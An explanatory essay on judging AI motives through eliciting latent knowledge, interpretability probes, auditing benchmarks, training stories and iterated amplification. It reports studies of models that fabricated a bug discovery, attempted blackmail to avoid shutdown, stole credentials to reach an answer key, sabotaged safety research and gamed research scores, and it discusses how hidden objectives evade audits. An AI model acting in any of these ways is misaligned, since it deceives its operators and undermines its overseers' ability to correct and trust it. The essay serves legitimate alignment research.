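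The obvious approach is to give the predictor a second output, called the reporter, which answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" Nobody can provide correct training answers when the video fools everyone, so the developers train the reporter on simple cases, where people are sure what happened, and hope that it will also be honest in difficult ones.

This training could produce either of two reporters:

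- A **direct translator** takes what the predictor has worked out and puts it into human terms. If the predictor tracks what is at every point in space, the translator finds the diamond's position and checks whether it is inside the vault.
- A **human simulator** works out what a person who saw the video and the list of actions would believe, and gives that as its answer.

In the simple cases, people's beliefs are correct, so both reporters give the same answers and training can't favor either for its accuracy. When the thief puts up the screen, the translator answers that the diamond is gone, while the simulator answers that it is safe. Mistakes in the training data favor the simulator, which reproduces them and so scores higher than the translator.

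Christiano and colleagues would count a training method as a solution only if it produces the direct translator and nobody can find a counterexample despite trying hard. A counterexample is any plausible way the predictor might work, even an unlikely one, that would lead training to produce a dishonest reporter. The reporter only has to answer plain factual questions about the world, not explain how the thief fooled the camera.

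ARC then held a contest, and its *ELK prize results* describes the main types of proposal among the 197 it received, with counterexamples to them. One proposal imagines a series of thefts in which the thief raises the screen faster each time, until it goes up between two frames of the video. The direct translator gives nearly the same answer for the last two thefts, but the human simulator switches from "stolen" to "safe". Developers could therefore penalize reporters whose answers jump when the predictor's internal state has barely changed. The counterexample is a predictor that stores its knowledge as sentences. Inserting "not" barely changes the stored text but reverses its meaning, so the direct translator's answers would jump too.

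Another proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary even when the videos look the same, since the simulator can't distinguish a real diamond from a perfect video of one. But a dishonest reporter could also vary its answers by choosing at random among stories that a viewer would find believable. Such counterexamples show that a method can't be relied on in every case, but they don't show that it would usually fail.

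If ELK were solved, the reporter could show that the AI had the information about the theft when it chose the plan, which would rule out ignorance as an explanation for the result. This wouldn't settle questions of motive by itself, because the reporter describes the diamond and not the AI's aims.

### Reading activations

Researchers can also study a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. A probe is a simple formula that uses these numbers to predict something about the model. To build one that detects dishonesty, researchers might record the activations from 1,000 honest answers and 1,000 dishonest ones, then find the formula that best separates the two groups. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart et al., 2026) cites an earlier experiment in which probes detected misbehavior by "sleeper agents", models deliberately made to misbehave in response to a trigger. Like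 the reporter, a probe learns from cases that people have labeled, so it may not work on deception that people fail to recognize.

Other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, don't need labeled examples of lying. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into many features, only a few of which are active at once. Researchers then work out what each feature responds to. One might respond to text about government regulation.

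In July 2026, Gurnee and colleagues, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, introduced the Jacobian lens, which turns activations into a list of words. A language model processes text in a series of steps called layers. For each layer, the researchers calculated how a small change in the activations would affect the model's final layer, both at that point in the text and later. They averaged the results over 1,000 prompts to get a matrix J. For a set of activations h, the lens is

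softmax(W × norm(J × h))

Here W is the matrix the model uses to turn its final layer into a score for each token, "norm" rescales the numbers, and "softmax" converts the scores into probabilities. The highest-ranked words are those the activations would make the model more likely to output in an average context. These words can reveal a concept that the model is using but never mentions.

Reading a model's internal states can help separate a wrong motive from an honest mistake. In a test before its release, Claude Opus 4.6 had to find a bug in some software. It failed, then decided to insert its own bug and present it as a discovery. The lens showed "fake" as the model wrote "add", before its text mentioned deception. An evaluator who saw only the final result might have blamed a lack of skill.

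In another test, Claude Opus 4.5 ignored search results claiming that Anthropic had disbanded one of its safety teams, and reported invented research instead. The lens showed "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that the model correctly recognized the results as planted. That explains why it left them out, but not why it reported invented research.

Gurnee and colleagues also tested whether recognizing an evaluation was keeping a model from misbehaving. Claude Sonnet 4.5 played an office assistant that learns that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the assistant down that day. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The researchers then removed the parts of its activations associated with words such as "fake", "fictional" and "scenario". After that, the model wrote that the situation was a test in 3% of runs, down from 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13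 of 180 runs (7%).

By the rule of three, the original 180 clean runs would have put the upper limit on the blackmail rate at about 1.7%. The higher rate in the altered runs shows that the clean record depended partly on the model's suspicion. It isn't an estimate of what the model would do in a real office, since altering activations may have other effects. In most of the altered runs the model still refused, often on the grounds that blackmail is wrong whatever its situation.

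The same experiment shows why a word appearing on the lens doesn't prove a motive. "Leverage" and part of the word "blackmail" appeared while the unaltered model was reading the emails, yet it never attempted blackmail. A model has to recognize an opportunity for blackmail to knowingly refuse it.

Results are clearer for models that researchers have deliberately given an aim. One such model had learned to exploit biases in the systems that score models during training, and to hide that it was doing so. The words "reward" and "bias" appeared in the lens's output even when someone asked the model to multiply 17 by 23. They never appeared for a comparison model without the aim. In a second model, which had learned to cheat on programming tasks, "secretly" and "trick" appeared as it began to answer ordinary coding requests.

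Two details limit what an evaluator can conclude from the cheating model. The lens showed nothing unusual on requests unrelated to coding, so an evaluator who tested only those would have missed the problem. The telltale words were also present before the model had practiced cheating, when it had only read documents about it, so they may partly reflect what it had read rather than an intention to cheat.

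Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that all misaligned thinking passes through the representations their lens can read. Models do much of their processing elsewhere, and a well-practiced form of misbehavior might become automatic, as driving does for people. The basic lens also reads only concepts that correspond to a single token.

### Auditing models with planted objectives

Researchers use auditing games to test how well these tools work together. One group trains a model to have a hidden objective, and another investigates the model without knowing the objective.

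Anthropic researchers led by Samuel Marks ran such a game in 2025 with the bias-exploiting model. The model believed, for example, that scoring systems preferred recipes containing chocolate, so it would add chocolate where it didn't belong. The game tested both black-box access, where teams could only exchange text with the model, and white-box access, where they could also examine its internal workings. Sheshadri and colleagues report that three of the four teams found the hidden objective. Four teams are too few to show how much difference the type of access makes.

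People can't play the same game twice, because they know the answer after the first attempt. In July 2025, Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* described an AI agent that played it repeatedly, using conversation, training-data searches and interpretability tools. The agent succeeded in 13% of runs. It often stuck to an early guess, so the researchers ran many copies and pooled their findings, which raised the success rate to 42%. If the runs had been independent and the pooling had always recognized a correct answer, five runs would have reached about 50%. The 13% and 42% figures may be optimistic, because the researchers used the same game while developing the agent.

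AuditBench tests a wider range of hidden behaviors. Sheshadri and colleagues trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available model, to each have one of 14 behaviors, such as flattering users, secretly favoring Russia's interests, or opposing AI regulation. Some versions learned their behavior from documents describing it and others from example conversations. The researchers then trained every version not to confess, using either a weaker or a stronger method. An AI investigator examined each version 16 times with each set of tools and submitted ten guesses per run. A run counted as a success if any guess was right.

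The investigator succeeded in 35.5% of runs with ordinary conversation and 58% with the best tool. That tool used a second AI model to write many varied openings for the target to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format. It succeeded in 86.6% of runs on models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession. But the average across all tools was 22.2% on models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training, and no tool beat ordinary conversation on these models by more than 2.1 percentage points.

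Tools that read or alter activations did worse overall than the best conversational tools, though they sometimes helped a lot. On one model that opposed AI regulation, ordinary conversation revealed the behavior in one of 16 runs. With a sparse autoencoder, the investigator noticed features related to regulation, asked about policy, and uncovered the behavior in eight.

In other cases the investigator had the right evidence but failed to use it. In one, features related to programming competitions appeared in a model that cheated on coding tests, but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and never checked for cheating. Much of the difficulty is therefore in interpreting the evidence, so a more capable investigator might do better with the same tools.

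### When an audit finds nothing

The higher the auditors' success rate, the more reassuring it is when they search for a hostile goal and find none. The last column of the table applies the earlier calculation for a passed test, again starting from a 20% chance that the system is misaligned. It assumes that auditors never mistake an aligned system for a misaligned one.

| Audit | Success rate | Chance of misalignment if the audit finds nothing |
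|---|---|---|
| One run of Anthropic's agent | 13% | 18% |
| AuditBench, hardest group of models, average of all tools | 22% | 16% |
| Anthropic's agent, many runs pooled | 42% | 13% |
| AuditBench, all models, best tool | 58% | 10% |
| The four human teams | 75% | 6% |
| AuditBench, easiest group of models, best tool | 87% | 3% |

Finding nothing is therefore some evidence that there is nothing to find, but for the first two audits this evidence is very weak. The assumption about aligned systems also needs checking. AuditBench's investigator always submits ten guesses, so it never reports that it has found nothing. A real audit has no answer key to show which guess is right. One tool, which altered activations to make models more honest, often led them to admit to misalignment they didn't have. The investigator succeeded only 22.3% of the time with this tool, partly because it followed these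 false leads.

An average can also hide large differences between goals. Using ordinary conversation, the investigator detected excessive concern for animal welfare in 60 of 64 runs, but it rarely detected a model that gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and treated everyone else normally. Repeating the search would have helped little in the second case, but a different tool raised the success rate to 14 or 15 of 16 runs on two of the models.

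Investigators can also look for the wrong kind of goal. When they received summaries of conversations designed mainly to reveal sabotage, their overall success rate fell from 35.5% to 30.9%. Many spent their time checking for self-preservation, which wasn't among the planted behaviors. So a search for a hostile goal provides evidence only about the kinds of goal it could have found.

Auditors might do better or worse with a real system. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that planted behavior may be easier to find, because narrow extra training leaves recognizable traces in a model's activations. But their investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, and a stronger one might have found more.

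A developer could get more relevant figures by planting different aims in several copies of the system under review. Auditors would examine these copies and the original without knowing which was which. The developer could also include copies with harmless extra training, which would help show how often auditors raise false alarms.

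## Judging by how the system was trained

An audit can find only the kinds of goal its investigators know to look for. Evaluators can instead examine how the developer trained the model. By this standard, a system counts as intent aligned if there is a convincing argument that its training process produces models that try to do what their operator wants.

Rewarding a model for doing what the operator wants doesn't guarantee that the model is trying to do that. Christiano's comparison with reproductive fitness in *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* shows that a system's motives can differ from the objective used to select it. Natural selection favored people who liked sweet food, which was a good source of energy, and many of their descendants now buy drinks with sweeteners that provide almost none. Selection kept the desires that had worked in earlier conditions, and training similarly keeps whatever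 computations earn high scores. Knowing what the developer rewarded therefore narrows down a model's possible motives but doesn't identify the actual one.

### The outer gap and the inner gap

Training can fail to produce the intended motive in two ways. First, the training signal may not match what the operator wants, which researchers call the outer alignment problem. Suppose a company wants its support assistant to solve customers' problems, and rewards it whenever a customer stops writing. The assistant is then rewarded when customers give up as well as when they are satisfied.

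Even with a perfect reward signal, the model may learn a different aim that scores equally well, which is called the inner alignment problem. Suppose engineers now confirm every solution before the assistant gets its reward, and in every training case the solution that works is the one in the company's manual. An assistant that tries to solve the problem and one that tries to follow the manual would earn identical rewards, and they would behave differently only once the manual is out of date.

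Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that training almost never produces a model that fully satisfies its objective, even a well-chosen one. They use a standard result that splits the model's shortfall from the best possible score into three parts:

shortfall = approximation error + estimation error + optimization error

Approximation error arises because a network of limited size can't represent the ideal solution exactly. Estimation error arises because the developer has only a limited sample of the situations in which the model will be used. Optimization error arises because training stops before it finds the best network for that sample. None of the three can be negative, so they can't cancel each other out.

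Estimation error matters most for motive, because far more models fit a limited sample than fit the whole world. Maier and colleagues give the example of an image classifier that learned to associate insects with leafy backgrounds and could fail when an insect appeared against a different background.

This result alone doesn't show that trained models have bad motives. A translation model that garbles one sentence in a thousand falls short of its objective, but it needn't be aiming at anything else. Maier and colleagues go further and argue that if developers optimize an imperfect objective hard enough, the model's behavior will plausibly start to work against what the developers intended. That depends on what the errors are like, which they acknowledge nobody has characterized mathematically. Their argument is a good reason to distrust the inference from objective to motive, but an evaluator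 can't use it to determine which motive a particular model has.

### Training stories

Hubinger proposed that developers write down a "training story" with two parts. The training goal describes how the desired model would work internally and why such a model would be safe. The training rationale explains why the training process should produce that model.

The goal has to describe a mechanism, because "a model that behaves well" would include one that behaves well only when watched. The rationale first states the constraints that any model must satisfy to come out of this training, such as getting a high score, and then explains what would favor the intended model over the others that satisfy them.

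Hubinger assesses a story for advanced AI with four questions:

- Would every model that meets the training goal be good for the world?
- Would such a model be capable enough that other models don't make it obsolete?
- Would the training process really produce a model that meets the goal?
- Is the process practical, compared with other ways of training a model?

The questions about capability and practicality also matter when judging a system that already exists, because a developer under commercial pressure may drop an expensive safeguard from training. The evaluator should therefore check that the training the developer carried out matches the story.

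A good story also makes predictions that can turn out to be false. If a developer claims that an image classifier recognizes cats the way people do, researchers can test the claim by looking for images that people and the classifier label differently. Hubinger also wanted to know whether training would still produce a harmless model if one of the story's assumptions were slightly wrong.

Many arguments that training will produce an aligned model rely on inductive bias, the tendency of a training process to find some solutions more readily than others. For example, a developer might argue that honesty is simpler to learn than deception. Such an argument has to be right before training begins, because it gives the developer no way to notice if training turns out differently. Checking the model's internal workings during training could reveal this, but repeatedly rejecting models that fail the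 checks can select for models that hide their aims, as it can with behavioral tests.

### A story for an assistant trained on ratings

Suppose a company starts with a pretrained language model, asks people to compare pairs of its answers, and rewards the model for answers like the ones they preferred. Its training story might look like this:

| Part of the story | What the company claims | How the claim could fail |
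|---|---|---|
| What the model is like | It works out what the operator wants and gives the answer it expects to serve that best | The description may be too vague for anyone to check against the model's internal workings |
| Why that is safe | It would admit a mistake even if no rater would notice | The operator may want something harmful, or the model may misjudge what the operator wants |
| Why it can pass training | Raters prefer helpful answers, so a helpful model scores highly | Raters may prefer some answers that are wrong but convincing |
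| Why training favors it | Pretraining has taught the model what helping someone means, and ratings strengthen that motive | Pretraining has also taught it what impressing an examiner means |

The last two claims can fail if, for example, a rater makes 10,000 comparisons and prefers the more helpful answer in 9,500 of them, but prefers a confident wrong answer to an honest "I don't know" in the other 500. A model that tries to help would agree with the rater 95% of the time, while one that tries to please the rater could agree 100%. Training would then favor the wrong motive, which is the outer gap.

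If the company hires experts who correct all 500 mistakes, both models can score 100%. The ratings then favor neither the right motive nor the wrong one, which is the inner gap. The company's case now depends entirely on its claim about what pretraining taught the model.

More comparisons can rule out specific rival hypotheses about a model's goal. For instance, raters could wait a week to see whether the advice worked, which would penalize a model that aims only to sound convincing. But a model whose goal is a high score would learn to give advice that works after a week. That goal fits every possible set of ratings, because training rewards the score. Making raters better at spotting errors, as amplification is meant to do, doesn't rule out this goal.

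### The coin at the end of the level

The clearest early evidence for the inner gap comes from game-playing agents. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) recalls a well-known case in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin. The coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right instead of seeking the coin. The reward was correct, but either aim would earn it as long as the coin stayed at that end.

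Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) define this kind of failure, called goal misgeneralization, as a program competently pursuing an undesired goal that led to good performance in training. The program's competence makes this worse than an ordinary error. An agent that stumbles around a new level is useless, but one that skillfully runs past the coin is using its abilities to pursue something else.

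These experiments prove that a correct reward doesn't guarantee that a system learns the intended goal. They don't show how often language models learn unintended goals, and a language model starts its later training with many concepts related to what people want, which the game agent never had.

### When a model learns to cheat

Evidence about language models comes mainly from reward hacking, in which a model gets its reward by exploiting a flaw in the task. A coding model might edit a test instead of fixing the program. Delaney and colleagues say developers should report reward-hacking incidents among the evidence about a model's motives.

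In late 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic trained models on coding tasks where they could cheat, to see what else the models would learn. According to CyberScoop, the researchers started with a pretrained model and taught it to pass tests without solving the underlying problems. The model then cooperated with hackers, framed colleagues, sabotaged safety research and reasoned about harmful goals, although the training had rewarded only cheating. This is an example of emergent misalignment, in which training on one narrow kind of bad behavior makes a model misbehave in many other ways.

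Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, reproduced the main result with Llama 3.3 70B. They used 103 coding problems and changed the tests so that correct programs would fail. The model could still pass by cheating, for example by ending the program before the tests ran. For comparison, they trained models on a version without these loopholes. They measured misalignment by averaging ten scores, eight for different kinds of misbehavior in simulated conversations and one each for scenarios where the model could blackmail someone to stop a monitoring system or frame a colleague. Misalignment rose as models learned to cheat, but it did not rise in runs where the model never learned to.

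The researchers prevented most of this with "inoculation prompting", in which the developer tells the model during training that cheating is acceptable in this case. Models that received this instruction still learned to cheat, but their misalignment scores were about the same as those of models that never learned to cheat. MacDiarmid and colleagues had found the same thing. A plausible explanation is that a model that cheats with permission has less reason to become one that breaks rules.

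Two models can cheat on the same tasks and earn the same rewards, yet end up with different motives because of a sentence in their instructions. Someone judging them by their training could not detect this difference from a list of what the developer rewarded. The remedy also doesn't always work. Jose and Stastny note that another replication, by Golechha and colleagues, found no measurable benefit from it in the models they tested.

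If telling a model during training that cheating is acceptable works, teaching it that belief beforehand might work too. Jose and Stastny then tested this plausible idea by training a model on about 56,000 artificial documents that presented reward hacking as a way to help developers find weaknesses. The model appeared to adopt the belief, since it expressed it when questioned, applied it to related topics and defended it in debates.

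After learning to cheat, however, these models were more misaligned than models that had never seen the documents. Their four runs scored between 0.37 and 0.55, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 for five runs without the documents. By chance alone, these four runs would have the four highest of the nine scores only 1 time in 126. A developer who had checked only the model's stated beliefs would have concluded that the method worked. Documents did work when they taught the model a new association between cheating and certain ethical views. Jose and Stastny suggest that adding an association is easier than overriding one the model already has.

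A small amount of bad training data can also teach a model to cheat. Khalifa, Khan and Tafveez (2026), in *Countdown-Code*, built a task in which a model can either solve a math problem or tamper with the code that checks the answer. When only 1% of the examples in an earlier stage of training showed cheating, the model learned to cheat and returned to it during reinforcement learning. A developer could easily overlook 1,000 bad examples in a set of 100,000.

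*Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports related results for two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3-mini. After training that taught them to cheat, both showed substantially more misaligned behavior on three evaluations, except that o3-mini didn't invent more facts.

That variation is larger in a later Anthropic experiment. In *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026) trained a model the size of Claude Opus on 80 of the company's real training environments that they knew were vulnerable to cheating. In simulations, the resulting model, "Hacker-Opus", stole credentials and attacked outside computer systems to get an answer key. Its chain of thought showed a strong desire to satisfy the grader. The model never made unauthorized attacks before this training, which is good evidence that the training caused the change.

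But Hacker-Opus appeared aligned in evaluations that had no obvious grader and no misaligned way to earn a high reward. The researchers found no evidence that it sabotaged research or tried to preserve itself, whereas MacDiarmid's models did sabotage safety research. Both experiments rewarded cheating, yet MacDiarmid's seems to have produced broad misalignment, while Hacker-Opus seems to have developed a narrower desire for reward. The experiments used different models and tasks, so we can't say which difference led to the different results, and current theory doesn't predict them.

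### Training away known failures

If developers can't predict which motives will emerge, they might still correct bad behavior afterward. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) asked AI agents to find training methods that do this for ten failures, including deception, flattery of a user's opinions and leaking private information. For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 spent up to 48 hours proposing methods, trying them on a small open model and sharing their results.

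Each method got about 30 minutes of training on one chip. The researchers measured how much of the gap between the original model and a perfect result the method closed on each of three to five tests. They combined these fractions with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. If a method closes 60%, 60% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 43%, but the geometric mean is 33%. If it closes none of the gap on one test, its whole score is zero, so an agent couldn't succeed by improving on one test and ignoring the rest. The researchers also rejected any method that significantly reduced general ability.

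For all ten failures, the leading method beat the original model on another test the agents had never seen. The gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and almost always to simulated multi-turn conversations. When agents worked toward only one test, the improvement didn't generalize, which suggests that developers who train against a single measure of honesty should expect their gains to generalize much less.

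The agents also did better than 28 human researchers, who submitted ideas for seven of the ten failures. On average, an agent run beat the best human idea after 6.4 hours. The comparison favors the agents, because they could revise their methods after seeing results and the humans couldn't. The reported score was also the best of roughly 150 attempts, some of which may have benefited from luck.

These results show that developers can deliberately change how a model behaves in situations outside its training. They are weaker evidence about motive, because part of the change may come from the models getting better at recognizing tests, as in the anti-scheming study. Chen and colleagues describe their tests as only proxies for misalignment in real use, and they didn't check whether the gains persist after extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. Since reward hacking can arise during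 that kind of training, a developer who keeps training a model after repairing it would need to test it again.

In an early test on a stronger model, a Claude Sonnet 5 agent trained an unfinished version of Claude Opus 4.8 with only about 2,400 examples. The trained model's alignment score reached 65%, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released. But the agent had been optimizing for this type of audit, so the score is weaker evidence of generalization than the results on unseen tests.

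When AI agents automate the research, the training rationale also depends on those agents. Of 1,601 methods the agents proposed, the researchers flagged 39 (2.4%) for cheating. In 26 cases an agent resubmitted an unchanged method to try to get a higher score by chance. In others it imitated a test's format or tried to mislead the reviewer, though none of these attempts became a method the researchers reported. Even honest agents could produce flawed research where success is harder to measure. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Aleksandr Bowkis and colleagues, warns that automated research could contain systematic errors that neither people nor AI agents notice, leaving everyone confident in a training method that doesn't work.

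### When developers are wrong about their own training

A training story is only useful if it describes what the developer really did. Many developers avoid scoring a model's chain of thought, because a model that loses points for writing down a plan to cheat may keep cheating without writing down the plan. Anthropic intended to avoid scoring the chain of thought but did it by accident.

According to Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, a technical error gave the reward system access to the chain of thought in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. An earlier error had also affected less than 0.01% of samples for Opus 4.6, mostly near the end of training. The reasoning of an older model, Claude Opus 4, was also exposed, apparently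 because Anthropic hadn't clearly decided whether to prevent it.

Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, estimated that checking 100 random samples would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of samples are faulty, the chance that all 100 look fine is 0.92^100, or about one in 4,000. But if a fault affects 0.01% of samples, the same inspection has only about a 1% chance of finding it. A developer can test for the rarer fault by changing only the chain of thought in many episodes and checking whether the reward changes.

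OpenAI has made the same kind of mistake. Its report, *Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL*, found no clear loss of monitorability in the affected models, which didn't include GPT-5.5, but couldn't rule out effects that are harder to measure. Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"* estimated that the evidence removed about 80% of the extra concern the incident would otherwise have caused.

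For a time, the developers and anyone who accepted their account of how they trained these models were relying on a false description. Neither company's disclosure shows that its models have bad motives, and Redwood Research's Ryan Greenblatt suspects that these accidents aren't the main reason Anthropic's models write down less of their reasoning than OpenAI's.

### How much a training record can establish

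The strongest reason to use this standard is that it can apply to situations no test covers, such as the RSA example or a real chance to seize power. If an evaluator understood which motives a training process produces, they could predict behavior in both cases. They also wouldn't need to worry that the model had recognized an evaluation, because a model can't change the record of its past training by behaving well. This protection weakens if AI systems carry out the training and keep the records.

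Nobody yet understands training well enough to judge a system this way. Researchers found by experiment that permission to cheat changes what a model learns from cheating. Teaching the same permission in advance was a reasonable idea, but it failed. Chance also affects what a model learns. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, some models trained without the documents learned to cheat and others didn't, even though a developer would describe their training the same way.

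Repeating the training process would help, but only many repetitions would establish much. Suppose a developer trains five models in the same way and somehow establishes that all five have good motives. By the formula for clean trials, (1 − p)^5 = 0.05, so the developer could be 95% confident only that fewer than about 45% of such runs go wrong. Training many small models is cheaper, but then the evaluator needs a reason to think that a large one would turn out the same way.

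Evidence of bad training is easier to use than evidence of good training. Suppose an evaluator would normally put the chance of misalignment at 20%, but raises it to 50% after learning that the model was often rewarded for cheating. If a misaligned model has a 10% chance of passing a certain test and an aligned one always passes, a pass lowers the estimate to about 9%, compared with 2.4% for a model with the usual history. The training record may also show that the test suits this model poorly. Hacker-Opus looked aligned whenever there was no clear grader, so passing a test without one would leave the estimate close to 50%. The evaluator would need tests with a visible score and a harmful way to raise it.

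## Iterated amplification measured against the standards

A model that learns from people's ratings may learn to convince the raters instead of helping them, and the risk grows as its work becomes harder for them to check. Iterated amplification is Christiano's proposal for training models on work that no unaided person can judge. It gives a human overseer a team of AI assistants, so that the overseer's judgment improves as the assistants do. Christiano's series of posts *Iterated Amplification* presents the proposal as an outline that developers can fill in with different methods for learning rewards, amplifying the overseer and making the result robust.

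### The cycle of amplification and distillation

Each round of iterated amplification has two steps. In amplification, a human overseer answers a hard question by splitting it into easier ones, giving each to a copy of the current model, and combining the answers. In distillation, the developer trains a new model to give the combined answer without the human or the other copies. The next round uses copies of this new model.

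In *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020), M stands for the model and Amp(M) for the procedure in which a human H answers a question with access to M. The simplest version of the scheme repeatedly trains M to imitate Amp(M). A more careful version also has Amp(M) inspect M whenever the training target changes. The developer can also reward the new model for doing what H and M together approve of, the form of distillation Christiano prefers.

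Distillation usually loses some ability, so a round is useful only if amplification gains more than that. If a model scores 50 on some test, a team of its copies scores 60, and the model distilled from that team scores 57, the round has gained 7 points. The team doesn't have to be efficient. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) points out that if ten copies together do only 10% better than one, the next model still has something to learn from them.

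AlphaGo Zero, a program that taught itself to play Go, improved in a similar way. It searched for better moves than it would have chosen without searching, then learned to choose those moves directly. The rules of Go determine who has won, but iterated amplification is for tasks that have no such measure of success, so a good answer is defined only by how H splits the questions and combines the results.

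### One question in two rounds

Suppose a city has to choose between a tram line and a bus network, and the first model can answer only simple questions, such as what price a planning document lists for a tram.

In the first round, H wants to know which design would cost less over 30 years. H asks copies of the model for the cost of building and running each one. Their answers are $900 million to build the trams and $20 million a year to run them, and $300 million and $45 million for the buses. H works out totals of $1.5 billion and $1.65 billion, so the trams are cheaper by $150 million. After many questions like this, the developer trains a second model to compare costs by itself.

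In the second round, H asks which design is better for the city. Comparing the costs now takes one question instead of four. H also asks which design would reach more people without cars, and learns that the buses would reach 40,000 more. H decides this matters more than $150 million and chooses the buses. The third model learns to give that answer, and in doing so learns something about how H weighs money against access.

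The third model's answer approximates that of a person whose assistants learned from a person with assistants. Each further round adds a layer to the tree of people and assistants. If everyone in the tree asks ten questions, the sixth layer below the top contains a million copies. Christiano calls the ideal limit HCH, for "humans consulting HCH". It is a person who can consult perfect copies of themselves, who can consult further copies, and so on without end. Nobody could build it, but in *Humans Consulting HCH* he called it his best precisely specified model of a person's "enlightened judgment", though he admitted it was problematic.

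HCH can only be as good as the ways people find to divide their problems. A mathematician may have an idea after spending months on a problem, and it isn't clear that a thousand people would have the same idea if each spent 15 minutes on a piece of the problem.

### What the scheme aims at

*My Understanding of Paul Christiano’s Iterated Amplification AI Safety Research Agenda* is a summary that includes Christiano's comments. In response to a claim that the scheme should prevent catastrophic mistakes, Christiano wrote that the purpose was "just to avoid intentional catastrophic actions". He wants AI systems that try to do what people want, never try to cause a catastrophe, and are competitive with the best systems developers could train by any other method. If a safe system were much less efficient, developers would have a strong incentive to use an unsafe one. The summary gives his estimate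 that a safe system needs to be about 90% as efficient as its unsafe alternatives.

William Saunders, an AI safety researcher, listed things that Christiano does not claim for the resulting system. The system may be unable to solve some problems that a person can solve, and it may misunderstand its user or take a catastrophic action by mistake. It may also be unable to design its own successors safely, even though each model in the scheme helps to train the next. An evaluator can rely on that help only within the procedure that the argument covers.

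### The argument by induction

The case for the scheme resembles a mathematical proof by induction, which shows that something holds at the start and that each step preserves it. It rests on three claims:

1. The first overseer is aligned.
2. If a model is aligned, a human working with many copies of it is also aligned.
3. If that team is aligned, the model that learns from it is aligned.

If all three are true, every model in the series is aligned, however capable it becomes.

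Saunders explained that what these claims mean depends on how much the overseer can see. A "high-bandwidth" overseer is a person who spends between 15 minutes and a day on a task and can read anything relevant to it. The main requirement is that they are trying to help. But some input, such as a misleading argument or a blackmail threat, could turn one copy of the overseer against the user, and that copy could then pass the input to the others.

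A "low-bandwidth" overseer avoids this by accepting only messages from a fixed list, which the developer can check in advance. Christiano speculated that a list of 100 million messages would probably be safe and one of 10³⁰ probably would not. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, 100 million messages cover every two-word phrase, and 10³⁰ cover roughly every seven-word phrase. The developer could write down H's response to each of the 100 million messages and replace H with the resulting table.

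Saunders concluded that in the low-bandwidth version, the AI no longer learns to reason as people do. People would first have to work out explicitly how to divide tasks into tiny pieces in a way that keeps the user in control. He became more nervous about the approach once he realized that Christiano thought this version was the most likely to work.

Even a small weakness in the second or third claim matters, because the risk accumulates over repeated rounds. Suppose a system has an independent 1% chance of losing alignment in each round and never regains it. The chance of losing it within 20 rounds is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18%. If people instead catch and repair nine out of ten losses, the risk per round falls to 0.1% and the total to about 2%.

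The middle rows of the table use AuditBench's detection rates for planted behaviors.

| Share of losses caught and repaired | Chance of a lasting loss in 20 rounds | In 100 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 18% | 63% |
| 22% (AuditBench, hardest models, average of all tools) | 14% | 54% |
| 58% (AuditBench, all models, best tool) | 8% | 34% |
| 90% | 2% | 10% |

These figures are optimistic in one respect. If a loss of alignment goes undetected, the misaligned model then helps check its successor, so the detection rate would probably fall when people most needed it to be high.

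Smaller steps would make each new model easier to check, but they would also mean more rounds. If halving the step size halves the risk per round, 40 rounds at 0.5% still give a total risk of 18%. Smaller steps reduce the total only if the risk per round falls faster than the step size. At 0.25% per round, for example, the total for 40 rounds would be about 10%.

### Good behavior that depends on weakness

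Stuart Armstrong, another AI safety researcher, doubted that alignment could pass from one model to the next at all. A model may be "nice" only because it lacks power or hasn't thought of certain plans, in which case its good behavior gives no reason to expect the same from a more powerful successor. A commenter gave the example of an AI with the wrong attitude to energy, which uses one watt at first and ten times as much after each round. Nobody has reason to object for several rounds, but after ten it is using 10 gigawatts.

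Christiano answered that he meant a stronger property. In his sense, an aligned model avoids acting against people's wishes and also judges the next model in a way that preserves alignment, including this ability to preserve it. Armstrong accepted that such a property would pass from round to round, but he found it much less intuitive than niceness because people would have to establish it in the first model for all the later ones.

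He expected most definitions of alignment to have one of three faults. Some would fail to carry over to the next model. Others would carry over only because they already contained everything people want, which would make the induction pointless. The rest would carry over but be too narrow to serve as a good goal.

One reply was that the early models don't need a fixed goal. They could recognize that they don't know how best to help, then ask people and defer to the answers for many rounds before acting on their own view of what is best. This removes the need to specify human values at the start. It doesn't fully answer Armstrong, because a model might defer only while it is weak. An evaluator would need evidence that the model keeps deferring when it has many more options.

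### When each overseer sees only a small piece

The second claim can fail even if every member of the team means well. *Paul’s research agenda FAQ*, which Alex Zhu wrote in 2018 and Christiano endorsed as a reasonable account of his views, gives the example of agents trying to increase YouTube's revenue. One group decides that more views would help. Another group, which doesn't know why anyone wants more views, increases the number by counting each view three times. Nobody intended to cheat the operator, but the organization as a whole is now pursuing something the operator doesn't want.

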